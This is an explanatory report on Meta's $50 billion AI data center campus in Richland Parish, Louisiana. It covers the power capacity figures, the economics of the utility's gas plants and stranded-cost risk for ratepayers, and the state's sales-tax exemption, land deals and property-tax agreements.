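# Meta's $50 billion AI data center in Louisiana

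## The campus, the companies and how utility customers pay for power plants

On July 13, 2026, Meta said it would spend more than $50 billion on the data center it is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana, and expand it to 5 gigawatts (GW) of computing capacity. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), about what one large nuclear reactor produces. When Meta announced the project in December 2024, it put the cost at $10 billion.

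The campus is in Richland Parish, a county (Louisiana calls them parishes) in the flat farming country of the state's northeast. It stands beside Holly Ridge, a community of fewer than 2,000 people with no town government. The parish had 19,822 residents in 2024, according to the census figures in Data USA's *Richland Parish, LA*; the U.S. Census Bureau puts the state's population at about 4.6 million. Median household income in the parish was $53,544, and 24 percent of residents lived in poverty, compared with 12.5 percent nationally. When the project became public, Fortune (2024) reported that the area had historically relied on agriculture and had an employment rate below 50 percent.

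Farming no longer provides most of the parish's jobs. In 2024, 7,325 residents were employed, with the most in health care and social assistance (1,323), followed by retail (895) and construction (659). The state expects 7,500 construction workers on the campus at the peak, more than the total number of parish residents who had jobs in 2024.

### What the computers do, and why they sit together

An AI training cluster is a very large group of computers that can work on a single job. To train a language model, engineers feed it text in batches, and after each batch the software adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to slightly improve the model's predictions. Thousands of chips split each batch, and each calculates adjustments from its portion of the text. The chips must then combine their results before the next step can begin. A training run repeats this cycle for weeks or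 months.

Companies put so many chips in one place because the chips have to pool their work during training. Chips that finish early sit idle until the slower ones finish, and they are expensive, so engineers want short, fast links between them. Companies can spread a training run over distant sites, but that is slower and more difficult. Answering users' questions with a finished model is much easier to spread out, since one person's question doesn't depend on another's. Each chip draws a kilowatt or more, day and night, and nearly all of that power becomes heat that other machinery has to remove.

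In *One Year In* (2025), Meta used the name Hyperion for the cluster that its Richland Parish data center will house, not for the data center itself. The press, including Fortune (2026), often uses the name for the whole campus.

### Who does what

Meta will run the computers and buy the power from Entergy Louisiana, a subsidiary of Entergy Corporation. Entergy Louisiana holds the local monopoly on electric service and is building the gas plants that will supply Meta. The Louisiana Public Service Commission (the Commission), whose five members are elected, decides which plants a utility may build and what it may charge. The Commission approved three plants for Meta in 2025 and is due to vote on seven more on December 16, 2026, according to *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (Hawkins, 2026).

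Louisiana Economic Development, the state agency that recruits employers, promotes the project and publishes the official estimates of jobs and investment. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital supply much of the money for the buildings. Meta (2025) announced a joint venture with those funds to develop the data center. Meta holds a minority stake in the venture and is the data center's tenant.

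### Three different counts of gigawatts

People who write about the campus attach the word "gigawatts" to three quantities, and the gaps between them run to whole power plants.

Meta's 5 GW figure is for IT capacity, the power available to the computers alone. Meta (2026) called it "compute capacity", and Louisiana Economic Development's release, *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, describes it as "5 gigawatts of IT capacity".

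Total site demand is all the power the campus draws from the grid at a given moment. It includes the power used by the computers and by the pumps, fans and chillers that cool them, plus the power that transformers and backup batteries lose as heat.

Generating capacity is the most power a plant or group of plants can produce at one time. Saul (2026) reported for Bloomberg, in *Meta’s Need for Gas Power Boosts Entergy Spending by $14 Billion*, that Entergy has said it aims for more than 7 GW of capacity from its ten gas plants for Meta.

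On the day of the announcement, the Washington Examiner story *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 10 million-square-foot Louisiana data center* (2026) likened the five-gigawatt facility to a power plant that could supply about 4 million average American homes. The arithmetic is right, at 1.25 kilowatts per home, but 5 GW is the power the computers alone can use. Running them would take a larger plant because they also need cooling.

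The public doesn't know the site's total power demand. An independent judge recommended letting parties subpoena information on power demand, but the Commission rejected the recommendation three to one in August 2026, according to *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* (McEwen, 2026). The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis (IEEFA), a research group critical of the gas plants, says only that expected demand is about four times the peak of the city of New Orleans (*Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents*, 2026).

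So any estimate of the power plant capacity the computers need has to use assumed numbers. In the example below, only the 5 GW figure comes from Meta, and the percentages are illustrative.

| Step | Assumption | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Computers at full load | Meta's announced IT capacity | 5.0 GW |
| Add cooling and losses on the site | 20 percent of the computers' load | 6.0 GW |
| Add losses on the power lines | 2 percent of what the plants send out | 6.1 GW |
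| Add a reserve margin | 15 percent | 7.0 GW |

The reserve margin is the generating capacity a grid has beyond its customers' peak demand. The grid needs this spare capacity to meet peak demand even when plants break down or close for maintenance, or when hot weather reduces the output of gas turbines.

The example's result of 7 GW does not confirm Entergy's similar figure, because it depends on the allowances assumed for cooling and reserves. With 10 percent for cooling and a 10 percent reserve, the result falls to 6.2 GW; with 30 percent for cooling and the original 15 percent reserve, it rises to 7.6 GW. Besides gas plants, the state's release lists three grid-scale batteries, purchased power, a project to raise the output of Entergy's Waterford 3 nuclear plant, and Meta's commitment to fund up to 2.5 GW of clean energy. A utility also shares its reserves among all its customers instead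 of keeping separate reserves for each. Still, under any sensible assumptions, 5 GW of computers needs noticeably more than 5 GW of dependable supply.

Entergy's first three plants total 2,262 MW, which Fortune's 2024 article put at nearly a tenth of the capacity Entergy then had across four states. All ten plants total more than 7 GW, or roughly three tenths of that 2024 capacity. They are all combined-cycle plants, which burn gas in one turbine and use the waste heat to make steam for another, which gets more electricity from the same fuel.

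### How a utility earns money on a plant

A regulated utility has no competitors for its customers and must serve all of them. In exchange, a commission sets its prices at a level meant to cover its reasonable costs plus a profit. The customers who pay those prices are called ratepayers. A shop that builds a second branch has no such arrangement and may not recover the cost.

A utility earns its profit on what it has built. Suppose, using round numbers rather than Entergy's, that a utility builds a gas plant for $3 billion and the regulator lets it recover the money over 30 years. Lenders put up half at 5 percent interest, and shareholders put up the other half, on which the regulator approves a 10 percent return. Each year customers repay $100 million of the original cost (the depreciation), plus the interest and return on whatever remains unpaid.

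| | Year 1 | Year 11 | Year 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid cost at start of year | $3.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Repayment of original cost | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Interest to lenders | $75 million | $50 million | $25 million |
| Return to shareholders | $150 million | $100 million | $50 million |
| Total in rates that year | $325 million | $250 million | $175 million |

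Over 30 years, ratepayers pay about $6.5 billion for the $3 billion plant, including about $2.3 billion in returns to shareholders. They also pay for taxes, staff, repairs and fuel on top of that. Utilities generally pass fuel through at cost, so they make no profit on the gas, but customers usually pay the difference when its price jumps.

Now suppose the utility could have bought the same electricity from another company for $325 million a year. Ratepayers would pay the same in year 1, but shareholders would earn nothing, because under this arrangement a purchase is an expense and carries no return. That difference is the whole incentive to build, and it exists even when everyone acts in good faith. It exists only if the approved return exceeds what shareholders could earn elsewhere at similar risk.

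Saul says that data centers in general give utilities a reason to build on a scale that ordinary growth in demand would not. Entergy raised its four-year capital spending plan from $43 billion to $57 billion, mainly for Meta's gas plants. The new plan still leaves out some of the cost, since most of the plants won't run until 2030 or 2031. At the made-up rates above, an extra $14 billion of plant would bring shareholders $700 million in the first full year it is included in customers' bills.

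Cost overruns also increase the return to shareholders if the regulator accepts them. If the $3 billion plant ends up costing $3.6 billion, the first-year return rises from $150 million to $180 million. The regulator can refuse costs it finds imprudent, and shareholders then have to bear them. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* that one of the plants Entergy is building for Meta is already over its original budget.

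### What happens when the customer leaves

The bargain assumes that somebody will buy the power for the whole 30 years. That is a safe assumption with a million households, since new residents replace those who move out. It is less safe when a utility builds a plant for one buyer.

Suppose the $3 billion plant serves a single data center, whose owner pays all of the plant's costs for ten years and then closes the data center. The table shows that $2 billion would still be unpaid. This is a stranded cost, the unpaid cost of a plant whose intended customer has gone. If the regulator moved all of it onto a million remaining customers, each would owe an average of $250 in year 11 for a plant that the utility would not have built for them.

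Several things can reduce the loss in this bad case. The plant still works, so the utility can sell its output to other buyers, use it to replace an old plant that was due to close, or offer it to the next data center. The regulator can make shareholders absorb part of the loss. The contract can also require the departing customer to pay an exit fee or a minimum bill, which the customer owes however little power it uses. Ratepayers bear only the part of the stranded cost that these measures don't cover.

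The dispute over Meta is largely about how much other customers could end up paying for the plants. Phillip May, Entergy Louisiana's chief executive, said in the July release that Meta is paying the full cost of the infrastructure it needs "during the 20-year term of its service agreement", and that this protects other customers from rate increases. IEEFA holds that ratepayers are liable for stranded costs if demand for AI falls short of what Meta expects. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because May's covers only 20 years and a gas plant can easily last longer. In the illustrative table, $1 billion is still unpaid when year 21 begins. A contract could cover that balance by charging the customer faster than the plant depreciates, or by requiring payments after the customer leaves, so the risk to other customers depends on the actual terms.

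May also argues that Meta lowers other customers' bills, which can happen when a new customer helps pay a utility's shared costs. Some of these costs, such as existing power lines, storm repairs and offices, barely change with the number of customers. If a new customer pays for its own plants and also contributes $50 million a year to shared costs, everyone else pays $50 million a year less in total. After ten years they have saved $500 million, but the plant in the example still has an unpaid balance of $2 billion. After 20 years they have saved $1 billion, which equals the remaining balance. Other customers could therefore save or lose a lot of money under the same contract, depending on how long the data center stays and what the plant is worth to someone else after the data center leaves.

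## 2024: how Louisiana won the project with tax exemptions and state land

Entergy knew about the project before the state government did. In January 2024 Entergy's Phillip May heard that Meta wanted a data center site somewhere in the South, and he hosted half a dozen of its executives in New Orleans. Days later, at a party in Washington, one of his staff took aside Anne Villa, then acting head of Louisiana Economic Development, and told her that Louisiana could be a contender. *How Louisiana made the deal for a Meta data center* (Riegel, 2025) reconstructs the deal from interviews with 12 people who worked on it. Governor Jeff Landry declined to comment and Meta offered none of its negotiators for interview, so the account is based largely on the recollections of Louisiana's side.

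Two Meta representatives met Landry at the governor's mansion in early February. Landry knew which company they worked for, but they didn't tell Villa or Phillip DeVillier, the speaker of the state House. They said they liked a state-owned site in Richland Parish, but the project couldn't go ahead unless they could buy servers and equipment free of sales tax. Landry told the others to put a deal together and said he would find a way to get the tax break passed.

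### Franklin Farm

Local officials had wanted a factory on this land for two decades. By 2002 they had decided that only the car industry would change the region, according to Louisiana Economic Development, and Entergy hired a site selector to evaluate the fields. In 2006 the state bought 1,440 acres from the Franklin family, hoping to attract a Toyota plant, but neither Toyota nor any other company came. Amanda Edge, who worked in economic development at Entergy, said the farm was always a contender but never chosen.

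Louisiana had owned less than two thirds of the site, which the state's announcement describes as the 2,250-acre former Franklin Farm megasite. Meta also wanted neighboring parcels that the Franklins had kept, which required separate negotiations.

Rachel Peterson, Meta's vice president of data centers, later said the company had been looking for a very large unbroken tract of land with access to energy, where it could quickly expand to gigawatts. Franklin Farm was flat, empty and already certified by the state for industry. Entergy told Floodlight that the area also had transmission lines and gas pipelines (*Louisiana senator helped secure Meta's largest data center*).

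Very few people knew that Meta was the customer. Officials called the deal Project Sucre, and the paperwork named a Meta subsidiary, Laidley LLC. Landry signed a confidentiality agreement with Laidley on April 23, 2024, according to WRKF's *Gov. Jeff Landry personally signed an NDA with Meta* (2026). At a meeting with his cabinet secretaries and key legislators, he had blank agreements passed around and made everyone sign. Meta's name became public on November 19, when Axios reported in *Meta planning big data center in Louisiana* (2024) that the company was behind the project.

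Meta wanted to buy the state's tract, but Louisiana law required a public bid. The negotiators therefore arranged a lease, with a promise that the state would work on changing the law. A 2024 bill let the head of Louisiana Economic Development lease an "industrial megasite" to a private company with the governor's approval, regardless of other laws. The bill limits that power to certified land that the agency already controlled on May 1, 2024, which closely fits Franklin Farm (Louisiana Legislature, 2024). Meta paid $732,000 a year in rent, with an option to buy for $12 million, according to Moneywise.

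In 2025 the legislature gave the agency power to sell property as well. Three months after that bill became law, the agency sold Meta the land for about $12 million, or roughly $8,300 an acre. The money went into a fund that the agency can spend on similar projects.

Without an auction, it is hard to know whether the price was fair. The state had failed to find a buyer for 18 years, which suggests the land was worth little without Meta. But in early 2025, State Senator Jay Morris and the Franklins paid $1.2 million for 80 acres across the road, or $15,000 an acre. Meta's plans were public by then, so that price reflects how much the project raised land values more than what the state could have charged in 2024.

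Floodlight focused on Morris, who had co-sponsored both land bills and voted for the tax breaks. He and his partners bought and sold land around the campus, including a tract they sold to Entergy for a power plant. Ethics experts told Floodlight that his conduct may have violated state law. Morris denies wrongdoing. He says he didn't draft the bills, they weren't aimed at any one data center, and his holdings are public record. Dane Ciolino, a professor of governmental ethics at Loyola University New Orleans, thinks the laws' general wording is Morris's best defense, but not a complete one.

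### How a broadband bill became Act 730

Legislators couldn't take up the sales tax exemption in the 2024 regular session because tax exemptions weren't allowed, but they could vote on rebates, which return tax after a buyer has paid it. Chris Turner, a Republican representative, already had a rebate bill to encourage companies to lay fiber-optic cable in rural areas. DeVillier told Turner he would have to "hijack" the bill but couldn't say why. Tan and Farrell report in *How Meta Got Everything It Wanted* that Landry sent an urgent message that April to his revenue secretary, Richard Nelson, telling him to get the bill passed because they needed it for something else.

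The final bill, the Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 730* (2024), kept the rebate of half the tax on broadband cable and added a rebate of all state and local sales tax for data centers. The House approved it 83 to 4 on May 15 and the Senate 35 to 0 on May 23, according to LegiScan's *LA HB827* (2024). Landry signed it on June 19.

Riegel writes that only one legislator on the House Appropriations Committee, the Republican Beryl Amedee, seemed to notice the change and ask about it. But Mckendry (2026), in *Louisiana Democrats helped bring Meta to the state. Some regret their votes*, reports that during the 2024 debate Vanessa LaFleur asked how the proposal compared with other states' and Denise Marcelle asked whether local governments could play a larger role. An official fiscal note issued before the House vote described the rebate as unlimited, so legislators could have known how generous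 the bill was, though most had no way of knowing who wanted it.

In a special session in November 2024, the legislature turned the rebate into an exemption, so Meta would no longer have to pay the tax and wait for an annual refund. The change took effect on December 4, the day Meta and Landry announced the project.

### What the law exempts

The current terms are in the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 47:305.73*. An operator must swear that its project will create at least 50 permanent jobs in Louisiana and that it intends to invest at least $200 million there between July 1, 2024 and July 1, 2029. Louisiana Economic Development then certifies the data center and signs a 20-year agreement with the operator, which the agency can renew for ten more years. If the operator doesn't meet its obligations, the state can end the agreement, and state and local authorities can collect the tax that was due.

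These thresholds are very low for a project of Meta's size. The required investment is 2 percent of the $10 billion Meta first announced, and the required number of jobs is a tenth of what it promised.

The exemption covers servers, software, networking equipment and cables, as well as the substations, generators, batteries, chillers, cooling towers and security systems that keep the computers running. Building materials, engineering, design and installation labor qualify if the operator uses them directly and exclusively for the data center. Replacements and upgrades also qualify, which could matter a great deal over 20 years because AI companies regularly buy newer chips.

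Meta still owes sales tax on some purchases, which cost little compared with a hall full of AI chips. The tax applies to office equipment and supplies, equipment Meta uses mainly for sales or transportation, and anything it rents for a year or less. It also applies to goods that become part of a building, unless they are on the statute's list.

*Meta's AI data center cost went from $10 billion to $50 billion* (Lake, 2026) reports that Meta still pays a 1 percent local sales tax on its purchases, and that the revenue has helped fund bonuses for local school employees. The statute, however, exempts qualifying purchases from both state and local sales taxes, and Lake gives no legal basis for the 1 percent tax. It may come from a separate agreement or from purchases that don't qualify.

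### What the exemption costs

Fortune (2026) used a combined state and local sales tax rate of 9.56 percent. At that rate, a company buying $1 billion of servers would normally owe $95.6 million, and under the exemption it owes nothing. If Meta does pay 1 percent locally on those servers, the public gives up $85.6 million rather than the full $95.6 million. The 9.56 percent rate looks slightly out of date, because Louisiana raised its state sales tax from 4.45 to 5 percent in January 2025. With that increase, the full tax on $1 billion of servers would be about $101 million.

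About half of this money would have gone to local governments. Legislators in Baton Rouge gave up the parish's share along with the state's.

The Legislative Fiscal Office, which advises legislators on what bills will cost, told them it couldn't estimate the lost revenue in advance. The state had still published no total by September 2026, according to Direct Message News' *Louisiana just locked in $81.6 billion in announced data center investment* (2026). The closest it has come is acknowledging that the law could cost "tens of millions of dollars or more each year", as AP's *Louisiana's $3B power upgrade for Meta project raises questions* reports.

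Fortune independently estimated the forgone tax at about $3.3 billion by applying the 9.56 percent rate to $35 billion of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. That averages about $165 million a year over the full 20 years, so "tens of millions" is probably far too low. Good Jobs First, a research group that tracks and often criticizes business subsidies, called the estimate conservative. It leaves out the buildings and cooling equipment, for instance, and the tax forgone on chips would double if Meta replaced them all once at the same price.

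### The property tax agreement

Meta negotiated a separate reduction in its property tax through a payment in lieu of taxes (PILOT). Property tax is due every year, unlike sales tax, which is due once, when a company buys something. In a typical PILOT, a public body takes legal title to the property, which removes it from the ordinary tax roll. The company then leases the property back and pays an agreed, smaller amount.

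The Richland Parish board that could have issued the PILOT was defunct. The negotiators turned instead to the Northwest Louisiana Finance Authority, which signed a term sheet with Laidley, according to International Rental News' *Meta planning multi-billion-dollar AI data centre*.

The first agreement ties Meta's largest tax reduction to a hiring schedule. To qualify, Meta needs the equivalent of 300 full-time workers by 2030 and 450 by 2032, according to AI News' *Louisiana Hands Meta a Tax Break and Power* (2025). The requirement rises to 475 in 2033 and 500 at the end of 2034, four years after the date Meta gave for the end of construction.

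Meta negotiated a second PILOT for the expansion it announced in July 2026. Its property tax falls by 60 percent if it creates 300 permanent jobs by 2032, and by 80 percent once it reaches 500, according to KPEL, a Louisiana radio station. The jobs must pay at least 150 percent of the state average, or roughly $93,000. WRKF's *Meta is investing $40B more to expand Richland Parish data center project* (2026) also reports the 80 percent figure, but the 60 percent step and the hiring conditions come only from KPEL.

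To illustrate the value of the second step, suppose the expansion is worth $10 billion and the local tax rate is $100 per $1,000 of taxable value. Louisiana taxes business buildings and equipment on 15 percent of their value, so the ordinary tax would be $150 million a year. Meta would pay $60 million with 300 jobs and $30 million with 500, so the last 200 jobs would save it $30 million a year, or $150,000 each. That is more than the $93,000 salary, so Meta would have good reason to fill those jobs even if it had little work for them. The saving would shrink as the equipment lost value.

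Accounts differ on who negotiated these terms. Susan Bourgeois, who took over Louisiana Economic Development in 2024, said at the July 2026 press conference that Meta and parish officials had settled the property tax without state involvement. That may be true of the second agreement. But in Riegel's account of the first, Mike Busada, a lawyer the state had brought in, worked on the PILOT, and the state pressed for its job requirements.

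### The promises of December 2024

Landry and Meta announced the project in Rayville, the parish seat, on December 4, 2024. The figures below come from Louisiana Economic Development's release, *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana*, and predate later changes to the project.

| Promise | Figure | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $10 billion | Meta |
| Floor area | 4 million square feet | State release |
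| Permanent jobs at the site | 500 or more | Meta |
| Indirect jobs in the region | More than 1,000 | Louisiana Economic Development |
| Construction workers at peak | 5,000 | Meta |
| End of construction | 2030 | Meta |
| Roads, water systems and other local infrastructure | More than $200 million | Meta |
| New renewable power, with Entergy | At least 1,500 MW | Meta |

Other documents gave lower job numbers. According to The Hayride's *Meta and Hyundai apply for tax incentives for multi-billion dollar projects*, Meta's application for state incentives listed 300 permanent jobs with a payroll of $26.1 million, which works out to $87,000 per job. Moneywise cites a regional study that projected about 326 jobs. The 300 could be the first step of the PILOT's hiring schedule and so consistent with the announced figure, but the announcement gave no schedule.

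### Did Louisiana have to pay?

The state argues that without the exemption, it would have had no project to tax. Bourgeois said Meta had made clear that it wouldn't consider a state without one, and her agency told Mckendry that the law was "a true go/no-go factor". Alabama, Arkansas, Mississippi and Texas already had similar incentives. If Meta would otherwise have built in one of those states, Louisiana would not have collected the tax it gave up.

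Critics reply that Meta had other reasons to choose Richland Parish. One told AI News that companies like to avoid taxes but wouldn't hire people there just to get a tax break. Edmond Jordan, who chairs the Legislative Black Caucus, has also questioned whether the law brought data centers to Louisiana. Meta publicly said it chose the parish for its infrastructure, reliable grid, business-friendly climate and good local partners. Still, a company that would pay $96 million more on every $1 billion of servers in Louisiana than in a neighboring state has a strong reason to consider the neighboring state first.

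The more the project is worth to Louisiana, the less certain the state needed to be that Meta would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Suppose the project brings the state $1 billion in benefits after accounting for the exemptions (an invented figure). If Meta would have gone elsewhere, the exemption gained the state $1 billion. If Meta would have come anyway, it cost the state $3.3 billion, on Fortune's estimate. To break even on average, the state needed at least a 77 percent chance that Meta would have gone elsewhere (3.3 divided by 4.3). If the benefits are also $3.3 billion, a 50 percent chance is enough.

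The evidence that Louisiana needed some exemption is fairly good, even though most of it comes from people who want credit for the deal. Meta asked for the exemption at its first meeting with the governor, months before anyone had to defend the law in public. It is much less clear that the state needed one this large. Busada said the negotiators didn't want to give Meta "a dollar more than we have to". Yet Texas, as Riegel describes its law, exempts data centers from the state's sales tax and requires at least 200 jobs, while Louisiana also gave up local sales tax and asked for 50. The PILOT partly makes up for this by tying the property tax reduction to as many as 500 jobs, but the sales tax exemption, which is probably worth more in the early years, doesn't depend on those jobs.

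Critics also say the project will create too few jobs. Fortune estimates that the sales tax exemption alone costs about $6.6 million for each of the 500 permanent jobs Meta first promised. Supporters answer that this figure leaves out construction work, indirect jobs and spending on roads and schools. They are also right that 500 jobs matter more in Richland Parish than they would in Dallas, since they equal about 7 percent of the parish's employed residents in 2024.

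Landry defended the secrecy by saying that companies don't want their plans to leak before they can close a deal, and that legislation is public once it passes. "There's no, like, Area 51 kind of secrecy," he told the Louisiana Radio Network. This is a better response to the complaint about Meta's business plans than to the complaint about the law. Turner, who sponsored the bill, told Riegel that he and his colleagues were nervous because the confidentiality agreement kept them from answering a lot of questions.

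Some legislators who voted for the law have since expressed doubts. Kyle Green, who chairs the House Democratic Caucus, told Mckendry he would probably have voted differently had he known what he knows now, and Marcelle said she would have looked at the bill more carefully. Legislators wrote the exemption to attract one company but opened it to any data center that qualifies, with no cap on the total, and Amazon and Anthropic have since used it too. By September 2026, companies had announced $81.6 billion of data center investment in Louisiana. If half of that went on goods that would otherwise be taxed, the exemption would cost about $3.9 billion, not counting replacement servers. In June 2026, Landry ordered Louisiana Economic Development to draw up additional criteria for companies that want the exemption.

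## November 2024 to August 2025: the first three gas plants

Entergy Louisiana did not have enough spare power for Meta's campus. On October 30, 2024, three weeks before Axios connected Meta with the project, Entergy asked the Commission to let it build three gas plants for one client, which its application called "the Customer". Ten companies and groups joined the case, docket U-37425. They and the Commission's staff sent Entergy more than 1,400 requests for information, according to *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (Entergy Louisiana, 2025). Meta took no direct part in the case, according to *Entergy Louisiana gains regulatory approval for massive Meta power project* (Muller, 2025), so Entergy answered for both companies.

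### What Entergy wanted to build

| Project | Place and due date | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Two 754 MW gas plants | Beside the campus, December 2028 | Meta, while its contract lasts |
| One 754 MW gas plant | Entergy's Waterford site in St. Charles Parish, December 2029 | Meta, while its contract lasts |
| A 60-mile, 500-kilovolt line from Mount Olive to Sarepta, and new equipment at the Sterlington substation | North Louisiana | All Entergy Louisiana customers |
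| Substations and lines that connect the campus to the grid | Richland Parish and nearby | Meta, in full |

Entergy put the cost of the three plants at $3.2 billion and their combined capacity at 2,262 MW. The Mount Olive line and the Sterlington equipment add nearly $550 million, according to Catherine Kunkel's *Direct Testimony* (2025). Kunkel, a consultant at IEEFA, testified for two groups that opposed the plan, the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists. Entergy put its total investment at about $5 billion, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025).

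Larry Hand, Entergy Louisiana's vice president for regulatory affairs, told the commissioners that Meta's computers could use up to 2.2 GW and other equipment would need some more. The three plants can generate barely more than the computers alone could use, so Entergy would also have to buy capacity from others. The Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Louisiana Regulators Rush Approval of Entergy, Meta Gas-Powered Data Center Plan* (2025) says the campus would use about three times as much electricity a year as New Orleans.

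In February 2025, while the case was under way, Entergy disclosed that Meta wanted more power and that the two companies were renegotiating their contract. The public version of the testimony blacks out how much more power Meta wanted. In late March the companies still had not agreed on the new terms.

### What Meta agreed to pay

Entergy's electric service agreement with Laidley, Meta's subsidiary, is confidential, so the public knows its terms only from testimony and from statements by Entergy and the Commission's advisers. The version Entergy filed in 2024 runs for 15 years, to November 30, 2041. It then renews for five years at a time, up to three times, unless either side gives 12 months' notice. The 20-year term that Phillip May cited in July 2026 came later.

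Under a separate contract, Laidley pays the full cost of the substations and power lines that serve only the campus. Entergy carries them on its books at zero, so it earns no return on them and can't charge other customers for building them.

Laidley pays for electricity under an existing Entergy rate schedule for very large customers with steady demand. It also owes a monthly minimum bill, which Entergy set to cover the plants' yearly costs other than fuel and the cost of any capacity Entergy has to buy for the campus. If the plants cost more to build than planned, the minimum bill rises to match.

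Lane Sisung, a consultant to the Commission's staff, said the minimum bill would cover "100% of the cost of the three new generators". That is true of each year's cost during the 15-year contract, but Entergy plans to recover the cost of the plants over 30 years.

Entergy adds the cost of gas for the new plants, and of power it buys on the market for Laidley, to a fuel charge that all customers pay based on how much electricity they use. Sisung said this wouldn't shift Meta's fuel costs to others, but he conceded that the plants' demand could raise the price of gas for everyone. Kunkel wanted a credit for other customers in case Laidley's demand raised overall energy costs. The settlement the Commission eventually approved has no such credit and lets Entergy add some of the plants' maintenance costs to the same charge.

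The settlement also lets Entergy hold back part of Meta's payments and release the money into rates over time. If this reserve runs out, Entergy can ask the Commission to let it recover the shortfall dollar for dollar. The rules for the reserve are in a confidential attachment, so the public can't judge how likely it is to run out.

### If Meta leaves early

If Laidley ends the contract within the 15 years, it owes a termination fee based on what Entergy originally expected the plants to cost, even if they end up costing more. If they cost 10 percent more than planned, or an extra $320 million, Laidley's minimum bill would include the yearly cost of that extra, but the termination fee would not. Sisung said Entergy had tried and failed to get a fee based on actual costs. He accepted the gap because the plants would still be worth something to other customers. The gap matters more now that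 construction costs have risen.

Susan Miller, a lawyer for the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists, pointed out that Laidley was formed only in March 2024 and said it had no money of its own. If she is right, payment of the fee and the minimum bill depends on the guarantee from Meta Platforms, the parent company, to pay what Laidley owes. Hand argued that the guarantee was safer than a bank's letter of credit because Meta was worth nearly $2 trillion.

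Miller questioned whether Entergy could enforce the guarantee, which is subject to New York law. At the staff's request, Entergy had obtained an opinion from a New York law firm that it could. Miller replied that the opinion wasn't in the record, so other parties had no chance to question it. She had a point, because although Meta could afford to pay, Entergy's ability to collect depended on the guarantee's wording, and the opponents couldn't test the lawyers' reading of it. After the campus changed ownership, the two groups' *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement* (2026) asked the Commission to look into the deal.

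Kunkel also warned that Meta could withdraw after Entergy had built part of the plants but before the contract took effect. She asked the Commission to rule out charging other customers in that case. The settlement does not rule this out, but requires Entergy to report every quarter whether Meta's guarantees match what Entergy has spent so far.

### The $650 million estimate

BriefGlance's *Meta Agreement Secures $2.65B in Savings for Entergy Louisiana Customers*, a summary of a later deal, says the first agreement came with a "$650 million commitment" to other customers, but doesn't explain how the figure was calculated. Entergy presented only one economic analysis in the docket of the effect on other customers. Its witness Samrat Datta did the analysis, and the result is redacted in the public version of Kunkel's testimony. The $650 million may well come from that analysis or an update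 of it, but the public record doesn't establish this. Datta's result was a forecast, not a sum that Meta had promised to pay.

Datta assumed that Meta would leave in 2041, when its first 15 years were up. Other customers would then pay the remaining cost of the three plants, and they would already have paid their share of the Mount Olive line. Entergy expected to need four other gas plants between 2041 and 2044, but with Meta gone it could use Meta's plants instead. Datta counted the cost of those four plants as a saving and added income from selling spare capacity. After he converted everything to present value, which gives less weight to money further in the future, the savings were larger than the costs.

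The result therefore depends on whether Entergy would need four new plants in the early 2040s. Kunkel found little support for that. Entergy hadn't included them in its 2023 long-term plan and hadn't modeled how they compared with other ways of meeting demand. She also thought Entergy's growth forecast was high. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the regional grid and power market, had forecast growth of 0.94 percent a year for the zone that includes Entergy Louisiana. She calculated that about half of the saving would disappear if demand grew at about that rate and Entergy didn't need the first two plants.

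This could turn a benefit into a loss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that avoiding the four plants saves $2 billion and other customers' net costs are $1.35 billion, for a benefit of $650 million. If Entergy would have needed only half of those plants, the saving falls to $1 billion and the benefit becomes a loss of $350 million. Entergy could recover some of the loss by selling the surplus capacity, but its earnings would depend on market prices 15 to 30 years from now. When Kunkel reran Datta's analysis with a capacity price of $73 per kilowatt-year, a MISO benchmark for the cost of new supply, she found a small loss, and at half that price a much larger one.

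Timing is another problem. Entergy said it takes 40 months to build a combined-cycle plant, and it expected to need the first of the four by August 31, 2041, so it would have to start building in the spring of 2038. But Meta has until November 30, 2040 to say whether it will renew, and by then Entergy would be about 31 months into construction. If Meta left, other customers could end up paying for a plant that was no longer needed. The settlement partly addresses this by requiring Entergy to find out whether Meta plans to renew, and to tell the Commission, before it applies for a new plant that it needs only if Meta stays. However, Meta still doesn't have to commit that early.

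Hand's defense was broader than Datta's calculation. He said much of the gas fleet in MISO's southern region will be old by 2041, with about 17,000 MW of newer plants aged 30 to 40 years and about 10,000 MW of steam plants over 55. If Meta left, Entergy could replace some of them with the plants built for Meta, which he called a half-paid gift. This makes it quite likely that somebody will want the power, but it doesn't show that Entergy Louisiana's own customers will need all of it in 2041 or save $650 million. Hand estimated that a customer's monthly bill would change by "plus or minus a dollar or so", so it could rise slightly.

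### What could remain unpaid in year 15

The table assumes that customers repay the $3.2 billion in equal yearly amounts over 30 years and that the contract begins when the plants open.

| End of year | Position of the contract | Share of original cost unpaid | Amount unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | First term | 83 percent | $2.7 billion |
| 10 | First term | 67 percent | $2.1 billion |
| 15 | First term ends | 50 percent | $1.6 billion |
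| 20 | First renewal ends | 33 percent | $1.1 billion |
| 25 | Second renewal ends | 17 percent | $0.5 billion |
| 30 | Third renewal ends | 0 percent | $0 |

Datta's own figure is close to the one for year 15. He expected 48 percent of the capital cost to be paid off if Meta left in 2041, which would leave 52 percent, or nearly $1.7 billion, unpaid. The unpaid amount could be larger because, under the contract as filed, the first term ends when the two Richland Parish plants are 13 years old and the Waterford plant is 12. With equal yearly repayments, about 58 percent, or $1.85 billion, would still be unpaid at that point.

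Sisung answered that a plant costs customers most in its early years, so Meta would pay for the more expensive half of the plants' 30 years. At the hypothetical rates used earlier for a $3 billion plant (5 percent interest and a 10 percent return to shareholders), Meta would pay about 63 percent of the plants' total capital charges in 15 years. That would help other customers, but they would still owe about $2.6 billion over the following 15 years, including interest and returns. Whether this was a good deal for them would depend on whether they needed the plants.

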